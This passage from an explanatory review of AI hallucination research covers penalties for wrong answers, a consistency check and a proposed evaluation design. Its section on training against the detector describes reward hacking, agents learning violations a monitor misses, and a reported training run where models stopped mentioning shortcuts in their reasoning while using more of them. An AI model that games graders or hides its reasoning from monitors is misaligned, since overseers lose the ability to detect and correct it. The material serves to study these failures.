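| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
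| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

On the original questions, the check lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But Gemini's wrong answers, calculated by subtracting the net score from accuracy, fell from about 28% to 9%. When the rule was stated, the check improved every score, including those at penalties of 3 and 9.

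The net score favoured the check even when the question didn't mention a penalty. The change in verdict therefore comes mainly from including errors in the score, not from telling the model about the penalty. Abstaining made no sense when the model was instructed to guess, so the researchers replaced the third step with a prompt to choose the better of the two answers. That replacement produced the small gains in accuracy under this instruction.

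Stating the rule changed how the models behaved. Without the check, GPT-5's net score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they still answered too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the check, so each would have done better by never answering.

Kalai and colleagues describe the experiment as stylised. They used default settings and didn't tune the models or equalise the amount of computation. The check needs two answers and a judgement for each question, while the plain model needs only one answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the check is better than a well-tuned alternative with the same computing budget. They also acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, so a test with unstated rules is closer to ordinary use. Sorting responses into right, wrong and abstained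 leaves no place for a hedged answer such as "I would guess".

Other studies of stated penalties have had mixed results. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), leading models in one study refused more often as the penalty grew but didn't maximise their scores, while another study found that abstention hardly changed with the penalty. A third found that models responded far more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors, even though the two are mathematically interchangeable. Kalai and colleagues saw similar performance with both wordings, but only in a small comparison.

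Testing a model with a wide range of penalties for wrong answers makes it easier to see whether the penalties affect how often it abstains. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) includes a version of the GSM8K math problems in which a wrong answer loses 100 points, so answering raises the expected score only above 99% confidence. A model that abstains equally often at penalties of 1 and 100 is either nearly certain of every answer it gives or not adjusting to the penalty.

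### Training against the detector

A penalty can apply only to detected errors. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the incentives of an AI agent that earns a reward for completing a task and loses points when an imperfect monitor detects that it broke a safety rule. If breaking the rule still raises the agent's average score, training can favour violations that the monitor misses, and more training can make the agent better at evading the monitor. Baum argues that a better monitor helps but doesn't remove the incentive.

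The same arithmetic applies to falsehoods. Suppose a made-up answer earns 1 point if the grader accepts it and $-\lambda$ if the grader catches it, while "I don't know" earns 0. If the grader catches a share $d$ of such answers, making something up has an expected reward of

$$(1-d)-\lambda d$$

which is positive whenever $d<1/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=3$, a crude falsehood that the grader catches 80% of the time earns −2.2 on average. A subtle one that it catches 10% of the time earns 0.6, so training would encourage it.

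Suppose that before training, 20% of the model's answers are crude falsehoods and 5% are subtle ones, and the grader flags 16.5% of all answers. If training turns every crude falsehood into a subtle one, the grader flags only 2.5%. A study that uses the same grader for training and testing would report an 85% reduction in falsehoods, even though the true rate is still 25%.

Google observed something similar in October 2026. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures on reward hacking from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Reward hacking is when a model takes a shortcut that earns the reward without properly doing the task. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning.

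| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who judged the run by the model's reasoning would have thought that shortcuts were disappearing. Features of the solutions suggest that the number of shortcuts rose by 26%. If so, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common, while openly discussed ones fell by only about 10%.

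In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. This supports Google's conclusion that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them, although the evidence comes from small runs.

The consistency check could fail in the same way if developers used it as a reward. A model can pass the check by learning the right answer, but also by giving the same wrong answer every time.

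### A decisive test

To test, for example, whether a penalty for falsehoods makes a language model state fewer of them without losing what it knows, researchers could invent 20,000 people, each with a birthday, employer, home town and spouse, and train the model on documents about them. Some facts would appear ten times, some once and some never. Each person would also have a membership number whose last digit follows from the others by a fixed rule, so that the model has a pattern to learn as well as isolated facts. A program could then grade every short answer and check whether the documents contained the fact.

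The penalty would apply only to false birthdays and employers, but the test would also cover home towns, spouses, membership numbers and whole biographies. A model that had only learned to avoid certain dates would improve on birthdays and nothing else.

To match coverage, the testers would adjust the methods until they all gave the same number of right answers about facts in the documents, and then compare the wrong answers. For biographies, they would count how many of a person's documented facts appear at least once in 20 samples. A model that avoids errors by writing only two safe sentences would score badly.

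The alternatives would include truncation sampling, an instruction that states the penalty, a confidence cut-off and the consistency check. The testers would try 30 settings for each method, give every method the same total computing time, and choose the best setting using a separate group of invented people. For the methods that need training, they would repeat the chosen setting five times with different random seeds. With 5,000 invented people in the final test, they could probably detect a fall in errors from 1% to 0.5% on any one kind of fact.

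Biographies need a judge that can read free text. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) tested 29 models on questions about his own life, where he could recognise every error, and then checked whether language models could find those errors. The best judges reached an F1 of 0.93. Such a judge could still miss 13% of errors, even with no false alarms. The judge in the decisive test should therefore be a model that none of the methods used during training, and people should check a random sample of the sentences it accepts as well as those it flags.

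The pattern of results would help to identify what a method had changed:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Fewer false birthdays and employers, but as many false home towns | The model learned to avoid only the penalized kinds of error |
| Fewer errors, but not at an equal number of right answers | The model abstains more without choosing better when to abstain |
| Fewer errors according to the training grader, but not according to the program | Training worked against the grader |
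| A gain over the default settings that disappears after tuning | A cheap alternative does as well |

Testers should decide in advance what counts as success. One reasonable standard is that, in all five runs, the method produces at most half as many falsehoods on the unpenalized kinds of fact as the best alternative does at equal coverage. Invented people are simpler than real ones, so testers should then try a method that passes on real questions, at stated penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, with no further tuning.
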